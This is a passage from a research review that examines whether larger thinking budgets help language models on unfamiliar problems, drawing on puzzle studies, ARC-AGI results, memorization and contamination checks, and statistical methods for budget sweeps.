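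These comparisons are between models, since Balachandran and colleagues did not vary one model's thinking budget. They did call each model repeatedly, and the extra attempts helped on all the tasks if a perfect checker picked out the correct answer. On GPQA, the best of five attempts by the weakest model came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average accuracy. The gap was much larger on the shortest-tour and logical-condition problems. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The small gap on GPQA is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning training helps there.

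A newer study, *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), did vary the budget, running 11 models at several thinking levels. The researchers wrote 820 problems with specialists in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and kept them private until after testing so that no model had seen them. Most of the problems have no single checkable answer, so language models graded the responses against a list of criteria, typically six. In several model families, ability rose by 0.6 to 0.9 logits from the lowest thinking level to the highest. On a problem with a slope of 1 on this scale, that would raise a score of 50% to between 65% and 71%. The gains shrank as the models used more tokens.

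Failed runs can make extra thinking look harmful. GPT-5.4 had a lower raw average at its highest thinking setting than at the setting below, because 2.3% of its attempts were cut off or empty for technical reasons. When Patel and colleagues treated those attempts as missing instead of wrong, the highest setting had the higher average.

The GIM problems are new, but they may not be new kinds of problem. They draw on common knowledge and realistic tasks, and unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, they do not require a model to discover unknown rules. On some of them, however, a memorized answer fails. One changes the classic puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river so that the textbook solution no longer works. The overall gains suggest that longer thinking can help on average even when a benchmark includes such problems, but they do not show how the models performed on those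 problems.

Newer results in medicine are more positive than those for s1. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort, and found that more effort improved results on nearly all the medical datasets with checkable answers. The exceptions were PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, and MedHALT-NOTA, where the right choice is "none of the above". The gain from medium to high effort was small, with the larger model's average win rate against the other models rising from 57.7% to 58.7%. These results show that the flat curve for s1 does not hold for medicine in general. But they are not clear evidence of transfer, because OpenAI has not published the training data for gpt-oss, which may well include medical reasoning, and the Medmarks tests include calculations and case analysis as well as recall.

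*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) reports that accuracy in diagnosis from several images generally rose with reasoning effort, but only to a limited extent. Most of the larger Qwen3.5 models benefited, while the smaller ones and the Qwen3-VL family did not reliably improve with more tokens. If a model had misread the images, longer reasoning could reinforce the mistake.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that raising a model's reasoning effort made no significant difference on ToMBench and ToMATO, two tests of whether a model understands what people think and feel. It found that slow thinking hurt performance only on more complex tasks of this kind.

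These newer tests give the most support to the 2025 finding that the gain varies from task to task. They provide little evidence on whether current models still gain so little on purely factual questions. Declines like those Gema and colleagues reported appeared only in particular models and may not apply to current ones. Sweeps on multiple-choice questions may also understate the harm from longer thinking. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it on 24% of free-form questions, compared with 11% of multiple-choice questions.

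### Three causes of a flat curve

If accuracy outside the training domain stays flat as the thinking budget rises, the model may lack a fact, lack a method, or already answer nearly everything it can, and each of these calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Effect of more tokens | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | More guesses, or more refusals to answer | A search tool, or the fact in the prompt |
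| Missing method | More attempts with a procedure that does not work | A worked example, or further training |
| Accuracy at its ceiling | Repeated checks of correct answers | Nothing; a harder test is needed to measure any gain |

The clearest case of missing knowledge is GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, where the model went from no gain to a gain of nearly 12 points once it could search.

A model can have all the information it needs in the prompt and still lack a method for using it. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked models to reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes, including backspaces. The task requires no outside knowledge, but the model must track single letters, which is difficult for models that read text in larger pieces. A 32B model distilled from R1 wrote about 2,300 tokens per problem and reconstructed none of the texts, while o4-mini used about 2,000 and reconstructed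 98%. Token count therefore doesn't seem to explain the distilled model's failure. It may have lacked a method, but incorrectly formatted answers could also produce a score of zero.

Supplying a method may restore the gain. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) describes a system that adds relevant worked examples to a model's chain of thought as it reasons. In tests with four reasoning models on three maths benchmarks, accuracy rose or held steady as the budget grew, even though the added text counted towards the limit of about 22,500 tokens. The system used its budget more effectively than ordinary extended thinking. However, a worked example can also supply a fact, such as a theorem the model had failed to recall, so these results do not fully separate the first two causes.

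The keystroke test also shows a ceiling effect. Raising o4-mini's effort from low to high tripled its output but increased its accuracy only from 95% to 98%, because there was little left to gain. On harder tasks in the same benchmark, the same change increased accuracy from 14% to 38% on ciphers and from 20% to 47% on restoring text with scanning errors. The ceiling can be below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. Warner and colleagues noticed that some of their grader models could correct poor reference answers.

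An average score can combine several causes. For example, s1 scored 73% on medical questions with four options. A model that knew the answers to 64% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 73%, whatever its thinking budget. It couldn't improve on the questions it already answered correctly, and it would lack the facts to answer the others, so its curve would be flat even if its reasoning skills had transferred perfectly.

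## Frontier models on puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar

Most studies that vary a model's thinking budget use exam questions and existing benchmarks, whose style may be very familiar from training. To get further from the training data, some researchers enlarge a known puzzle until its solution is longer than any likely to appear in that data. Others invent games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The developers of the strongest models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that either kind of problem is new to them.

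### Larger versions of known puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, the player makes red and blue checkers on a line swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

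The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. The models at first used more thinking tokens on larger puzzles, but used fewer near the point of collapse, although they were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was sharpest for o3-mini and milder for Claude.

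Shojaee and colleagues also compared Claude and R1 with versions that do not think before answering, giving each the same total number of tokens across repeated attempts. The non-thinking versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the thinking versions did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones regardless of compute. However, nobody made the models continue reasoning past the point where they stopped. The falling token counts therefore show that the models ended their reasoning early on the hardest puzzles, but not that further thinking would have been useless.

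### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that some solutions were too long to write out. The prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so a model that rewrote its list after each of $M$ moves would need about

$$10\,(1+2+\dots+M) \approx 5M^2$$

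tokens. That is about 20,000 tokens for six disks and 81,000 for seven, which is over the limit. A model that wrote the list only once could manage 12 disks in about 41,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models failed well within the token limit, and they removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The first wrong move also came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. The models might have used as many tokens as the quadratic estimate predicts, but their actual token use shows that they mostly didn't reach the limit.

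A second objection was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that River Crossing with a three-person boat has no solution for more than five pairs of actors and agents, so the original experiment had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The revised version omits those sizes. The main finding on this puzzle still holds, because most models failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

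### How small errors produce a collapse

A sudden drop in accuracy does not require a sudden loss of ability. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, note that if a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, it completes $L$ moves without an error with probability of about $p^L$. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

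| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time goes from solving most puzzles to solving almost none as a few disks are added, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. This suggests that extra thinking could help by letting the model check each move. If checking raised accuracy per move from 99% to 99.9%, the success rate on eight disks would rise almost tenfold.

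A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. A first error around move 40 implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. In one comparison, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The models therefore made more errors per move on larger puzzles. Random sampling doesn't explain the collapse either, because R1 also collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its output, slightly earlier in the case of the Tower of Hanoi.

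Giving the models a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not meaningfully improve their performance, so they were failing to carry out a method rather than lacking one.

The number of moves a puzzle requires does not fully explain whether a model solves it. Claude solved five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles in 31 moves but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, typically making its first error around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. This is a reasonable guess, but they could not check that data.

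*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, succeeds on Blocks World problems and that its thinking tokens grow linearly with the complexity of the plan. Summaries of its reasoning show it listing the blocks on top of each block it needs and removing them in order. Thinking less as problems get harder was therefore a property of particular models, and later training may have removed it.

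### Long searches through graphs and proofs

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses problems that avoid the output-length objection. Each prompt lists connections between numbered points, and the model must find a path from one point to another. Difficulty depends on how far ahead the model must search to choose the correct first step, which Rameshkumar and colleagues call the lookahead. In an existing benchmark of such problems, the average lookahead was below two even in the hardest category, and R1 solved 96% and o3-mini 99%. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated problems with lookaheads of up to 800.

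Accuracy fell abruptly to zero, in most cases at lookaheads of around 100 to 200 and sooner when the starting point had more branches. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits and generally wrote less as the lookahead grew. When the same problems appeared as chains of statements such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", the reasoning models began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. They had to give only the next step of the proof, and on long problems with two or four possible steps, their accuracy settled near chance. The full o3 model used many tokens on the longest proofs and still did no better than chance, so short outputs cannot fully explain the failures.

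In a simpler test, each point led to only one other. Accuracy still fell on long paths when the prompt listed the connections in random order, but every model was almost perfect when the prompt listed them in the order of the path. The models could follow a long path but often failed to find the next connection in a long, disordered list. In 15 of 20 failed attempts that the researchers read, R1 had overlooked a necessary connection partway along and then reasoned consistently from the mistake. Rereading the list might have caught many of these errors, but the experiment did not vary the thinking budget.

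Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models do not generalize beyond the complexity of their training examples. Their evidence is indirect because the models' training data were unavailable. They instead measured complexity in large public collections of graphs and proofs, and found that most graph problems in those collections were much easier than the ones models failed on.

Utsho and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with nine puzzles and six models. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, and both usually reached higher difficulty levels than the other models before failing. Average accuracy still fell sharply as difficulty increased, most steeply between levels three and four. Success on one puzzle did not predict success on another. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level but failed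 early on several puzzles with many interacting constraints. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the easiest Sudoku level, and no model solved a harder one. This may be partly because the grading counted any answer in the wrong format as a failure.

The paper also concludes that larger token budgets do not make reasoning reliable, because longer chains of thought were not consistently more accurate on hard problems. But the token budget stayed fixed and the models chose how much to write, so harder problems may have caused both the long chains and the errors.

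All of these puzzles belong to well-known task families, so the results mostly concern length and difficulty and provide little evidence about problems that need an unfamiliar method.

### o3 and the first ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to require new solution methods. In the original version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule and requires only basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry.

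Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI for years, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 at two compute levels and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Test | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
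| 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The larger setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private tasks, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute. ARC Prize took this gain as evidence that more compute improves performance on novel problems. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample (total tokens divided by the number of samples), so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer thinking.

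More attempts may be unusually useful on these tasks because the example pairs provide a check that many unfamiliar problems lack. If a proposed rule fails to reproduce one of the examples, the solver can reject it without knowing the answer to the test grid.

The puzzles were also more familiar to o3 than they appeared. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The semi-private tasks used different rules, but o3 had trained on the same format and general kind of problem. The result shows a gain from extra compute on new rules within a familiar type of task.

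### The knowledge-coverage claim

By the end of 2025, the benchmark's organizers had become more skeptical about what high scores meant. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that AI reasoning works reliably only when the pretraining data cover the subject well and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. On their view, human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. More thinking would therefore help a model recombine what it knows but would not make up for relevant knowledge it lacks.

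They cite successes on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and in international mathematics and programming competitions. All of these domains have plentiful data and checkable answers. The successes are consistent with the claim but do not test it, since that would also require domains with poor coverage where similar models failed.

Their most specific evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colors, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. This strongly suggests that its training data included plenty of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much that material raised the score or tell whether developers intended the effect.

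The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how such training could work without a leak of the private tasks. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this process can produce millions of examples. The private puzzles then resemble ones the model has already practised, so solving them requires little adaptation at test time.

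Extra compute continued to help on ARC-AGI-2. The company Poetiq built a harness (software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions) that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. Accuracy rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues consider this compatible with their claim, since refinement still requires the underlying model to contain enough knowledge of the domain. But this makes the claim hard to disprove, because any success can be attributed to knowledge that nobody outside the developer can inspect.

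### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was meant to be much harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 games played on a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried not to make them resemble existing games.

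The designers also tested the games for novelty. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solution programs joined together, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should be of limited help. The designers included a game only if at least two members of the public completed it on their first attempt.

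The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human takes $h$ actions to complete a level and the model takes $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. The test stops the model at five times the human median, later levels count for more, and a game's total cannot exceed 100%. Only actions in the game are counted, not thinking. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that the model solved 40% of the games, and extra thinking can raise the score by reducing the number of actions on levels the model would have completed anyway.

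When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined recordings of the two models' games to look for the causes of their low scores. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder reported 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

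### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

The Astra results are unusually informative because ARC Prize varied both the effort setting and the harness. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write in its visible reply. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs on the semi-private games:

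| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points on games whose rules the model had to discover. This is a large gain, but each increase in effort added less than the one before, from 21 points between low and medium to 3 between extra high and maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such leveling off as typical.

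However, the gain to maximum effort was only 27.5 points when measured from no thinking effort, because Astra scored twice as high at that setting as it did at low effort. ARC Prize does not explain the dip. Without a separate thinking stage, the model may have worked through the problem in its visible reply, which the launch version of the standard harness would have carried over in full to the next turn. At low effort, it may have done a little hidden thinking, lost it after each action and written only sparse notes. The full text of the replies would show whether this is right.

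The costs show that effort per step is different from total compute, and that in a game with many steps, more effort on each step can reduce the total cost. In the standard harness, the maximum-effort run scored highest and cost the least, about two-thirds as much as the low-effort run. In the provider's harness, the cost fell with every increase in effort, probably because a model that works out the rules sooner needs fewer actions, and every action requires another request. Plotting Astra's scores against dollars instead of effort would therefore make additional computation look useless or even harmful.

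### How much of the gain was about memory?

In the provider's harness, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the best score did not come at maximum effort. The semi-private set has 55 games, each worth about 1.8 points, so this range is equivalent to less than two games. Preserving the model's reasoning almost eliminated the gain from a larger compute budget.

Switching from the standard harness to the provider's at the same effort level had a larger effect on Astra's score than most changes in effort. It added 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 at maximum, where the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. The model could infer nearly all the unfamiliar rules when it did not have to reconstruct its earlier reasoning, so an inability to infer them was not the main reason for its lower score in the standard harness.

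This may also explain why more effort helped so much in the standard harness. Before each action, the model had to recover the state of the game and the rules from its own notes. More effort could help it write better notes and recover more from them. Astra developed a compact notation, part code and part algebra, for recording objects, rules and planned moves. Much of the 45-point gain may therefore have come from compensating for lost memory rather than from better reasoning about new rules.

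The flat scores in the provider's harness do not prove this, because they are close to the maximum. A clear test would vary the effort on harder games, where the model scores about 50% with its reasoning preserved.

Memory alone was not enough for earlier models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness with memory and code execution that scored only 5.2% on the easier public games in May 2026, while more specialized harnesses reached 38.1% and 63.1%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness from Duke University, which let the model search its past actions by writing Python code, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Duke researchers had developed the harness on three other public games. A suitable harness could reveal ability a model already had, but Astra's advantage on nearly every game must also come from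 the model itself.

### Were the games still unfamiliar?

ARC Prize's report on Astra does not say whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so memorizing the public set would not produce scores near 100%. But training on many automatically generated games could have taught the model more general habits, such as testing each key in turn and recording what it does. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper identifies such training as a way to raise scores without improving performance in any other domain. The official leaderboard is meant to discount such training, but ARC Prize can't inspect a developer's training data.

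Later results don't settle the matter either. By late November 2026, models from three developers had come close to a perfect score, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, while many smaller or cheaper models had barely started:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
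| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Inkling 2 Small is within two points of the leaders on the original puzzles but more than 95 points behind on the games. The game scoring exaggerates this gap because it squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that completes every level with five times as many actions as a human scores only about 4%. Even so, these models' skill at static grid puzzles did not transfer to the games. The leaders may have crossed a threshold in general ability, or their developers may have trained them on interactive games. Both explanations are consistent with game scores rising from below 1% to nearly 100% in about half a year.

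The knowledge-coverage claim, at least in its strong form, no longer holds for the leading models if they had little training on such games. If they had a lot, the benchmark stopped measuring what its designers intended. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. The games also give feedback after every action, so a model can test a guess immediately instead of relying on further thought.

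### Open problems and research judgement

Unsolved mathematical problems are new in a stronger sense, because no training text contains a correct solution. Djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude and which the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed by computer in November. These results show that models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. But the problems came from one of the domains models are trained on most heavily, where a proof checker can reject every faulty attempt. The results also do not isolate the effect of a larger thinking budget, since Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

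Judging which research is worth doing has no such checker. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang's rerun in November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found two newer models near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, scores can vary by about five points either way by chance, so a score slightly below 50% does not mean a model's judgement is worse than random. GPT-6.2 nevertheless had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Testing whether more thinking would improve its choices would require running the same pairs at several effort levels.

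## How to detect that extra thinking does not help

A budget sweep, which runs one model at several thinking budgets, can reveal a failure to transfer if it covers both a familiar and an unfamiliar task family. Other methods take less compute or help explain why extra thinking does not improve performance, and a few work without known correct answers. All of these methods can produce misleading results, for different reasons.

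### Comparing budget gains

For each family, the experimenter fits a straight line

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_2 C$$

where $C$ is the thinking budget in tokens. The intercept $a$ absorbs differences in difficulty, and the slope $b$ is the number of points gained from each doubling. If $b$ is clearly smaller for the unfamiliar family, the gain has not fully transferred. The budgets, the prompt and the way of enforcing the limit have to be the same for both families.

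Small tests often cannot settle the matter. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 73%, the standard error of one accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times 0.27}{200}}\approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

A gain is the difference between two accuracies, so with independent runs its standard error is $\sqrt2$ times as large as that of a single accuracy, about 4.4 points. The difference between two gains has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and it must exceed 12.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The largest gains that Yong and colleagues measured for s1 were 11.5 points in STEM and 0.8 points in medicine. These differ by 10.7 points, which would not be significant with 200 questions per family. An 80% chance of detecting a difference this large would require about 540 questions per family.

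This calculation treats the questions at the two budgets as unrelated. If the model answers the same questions at both budgets, the noise comes only from questions where the result changes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such question-level differences for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model at two budgets. It also recommends sampling several answers to each question. With $n$ questions and $R$ runs at each budget, the standard error of a paired gain is

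$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ measures how much the true gain varies between questions and $\sigma_r^2$ measures the randomness of single runs. As an illustration, suppose the larger budget changes the result on 15% of the familiar questions and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, and that $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.08 in both families.

| Design, 200 questions per family | Standard error of the difference between gains | Smallest significant difference |
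|---|---|---|
| Two budgets, independent runs | 6.3 points | 12.3 points |
| Five budgets, independent runs | 5.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Two budgets, same questions | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Two budgets, same questions, eight runs each | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |

Pairing helps far more than adding budgets. Repeated runs help too, but the number of questions limits how much, and the analysis must not count repeated runs as new questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

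Showing that extra thinking does not help takes more data than showing that two gains differ. In the paired design with one run, the 95% interval for the 0.8-point gain on unfamiliar problems is −3.6 to 5.2, so a useful gain remains possible. With eight runs, the interval narrows to −1.6 to 3.2. An experimenter who had decided beforehand that gains under 5 points don't matter could then call the curve flat. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance and adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent in a budget sweep is to run one budget twice and check that the measured gain is close to zero.

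A low budget that cuts the model off mid-reasoning can make extra thinking look more useful than it is, and collecting more data does not correct this. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* found that performance rose clearly with the enforced length limit even for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. The treatment of unfinished answers matters just as much. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), forcing Qwen3.5-4B to answer at a limit of about 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA, 14.5 on a coding test and 8.9 on AIME. A sweep that marked unfinished answers wrong would therefore show a large gain on GPQA, mostly because the model reached an answer more often at higher limits. *Concise-9B* (2026) likewise concludes that a larger budget helps because it lets a long chain finish. An experimenter should force an answer at every limit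 and report how many chains the limit cut off.

A model may also stop before it reaches the token limit, so that raising the limit changes nothing. Forcing it to continue partly tests whether early stopping is why extra thinking doesn't help. *Budget Internalization* did this with a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had lost its test-time scaling after RLVR at a fixed 4,000-token budget. Making the model generate more tokens did not restore the scaling, so early stopping did not fully explain the loss.

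Even a clear difference in slopes could come from the training or the questions. As with s1, separating the two effects would require a second model trained on the other family.

### Fresh and altered problems

A budget sweep requires the experimenter to know which problems are familiar. If the model has memorized some answers, it can produce them without thinking, which makes the curve for the familiar family too flat. Suppose a model recalls 40% of the answers at any budget, and a larger budget raises its accuracy on the rest by 20 points. The measured gain on the whole family is only 12 points, so a 12-point gain on new problems would look like perfect transfer.

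Changing a problem's wording but not its answer can expose memorized answers. In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to move problems into new settings, for example by turning two unknowns in a logarithm equation into the growth rates of two plants. They also made three noisy copies of each problem, one with typing errors and two with irrelevant text at the end. Three mathematics students checked the altered versions of all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME and found that the original answers still held.

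| Model | AIME 1983–2023, original | Altered | AIME 2024, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 75.2% | 57.4% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drops on the older problems to leakage into the training data. But the scoring rule exaggerates all the drops, because it averages the result on the new setting with the worst result on the three noisy copies. A model that solved every problem 90% of the time, regardless of wording, would get all three copies right only 73% of the time and score about 81%. Since the rule applies to both sets, the difference between old and new problems is better evidence than the drops themselves. Still, each model was run only once, and a five-point drop on the 2024 AIME is one and a half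 problems.

In a separate test, accuracy on the reworded problems still rose as Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced more samples and a learned scorer chose among them. Rewording a problem does not change how to solve it, so it can reveal that a model memorized the answer, but not that the model lacks a method for a new task family.

A more direct check is whether the model can complete test problems from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's exact completions fell to zero and its correct answers to 2%.

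This matters for the many studies of transfer that start from Qwen2.5 models. Several groups reported that RLVR improved these models' maths even with random or wrong rewards. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the pretraining text. There, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They conclude that the earlier gains came from recalling leaked answers. The comparison is imperfect because long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition maths and needed a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one.

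A recitation test and a search for copied text can both miss problems that appeared in the training data with different wording. Freshly generated problems rule out memorized answers, but they may still be of a type that appeared in training.

### Solutions found and answers submitted

When a model samples many answers, a flat curve can mean that it never finds a solution or that it finds one and fails to choose it. Comparing pass@k with the accuracy of the submitted answer separates the two. Hariri and colleagues extend pass@k to a full profile. If the model solves problem $q$ with probability $p_q$ on each attempt, then

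$$S_{k,t}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}(k,p_q)\ge t\right]$$

is the expected share of the $Q$ problems on which at least $t$ of $k$ attempts succeed. Pass@k is $S_{k,1}$, and $S_{k,k}$ is the share on which every attempt succeeds. Two invented models that both average 50% on one attempt show why the whole profile is useful:

| Out of eight attempts | Always solves half the problems | Solves every problem half the time |
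|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 50% | 99.6% |
| At least five correct | 50% | 36% |
| All eight correct | 50% | 0.4% |

More samples are useless to the first model. The second could gain a lot from them if something could pick out its correct answers.

Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from each of 20 model configurations. The median pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, rose from 56% with one attempt to 82% with 80, but the median share of problems with all 80 answers correct was only 15%. The configuration with the best single-attempt accuracy, 75.6%, produced at least one correct answer in 80 attempts on 91.7% of problems, but voting among its answers raised accuracy only to 78.3%. When the answer with the highest average token log-probability was chosen instead, accuracy fell to 65.8% as the number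 of candidates grew.

They also ran gpt-oss-20b at three effort levels on 186 newer competition problems. A second model, Qwen3.6, scored each answer without seeing the answer key, and the system submitted the highest-scoring answer.

| Effort | At least one of 80 correct | Submitted answer correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 points |
| Medium | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 points |
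| High | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 points |

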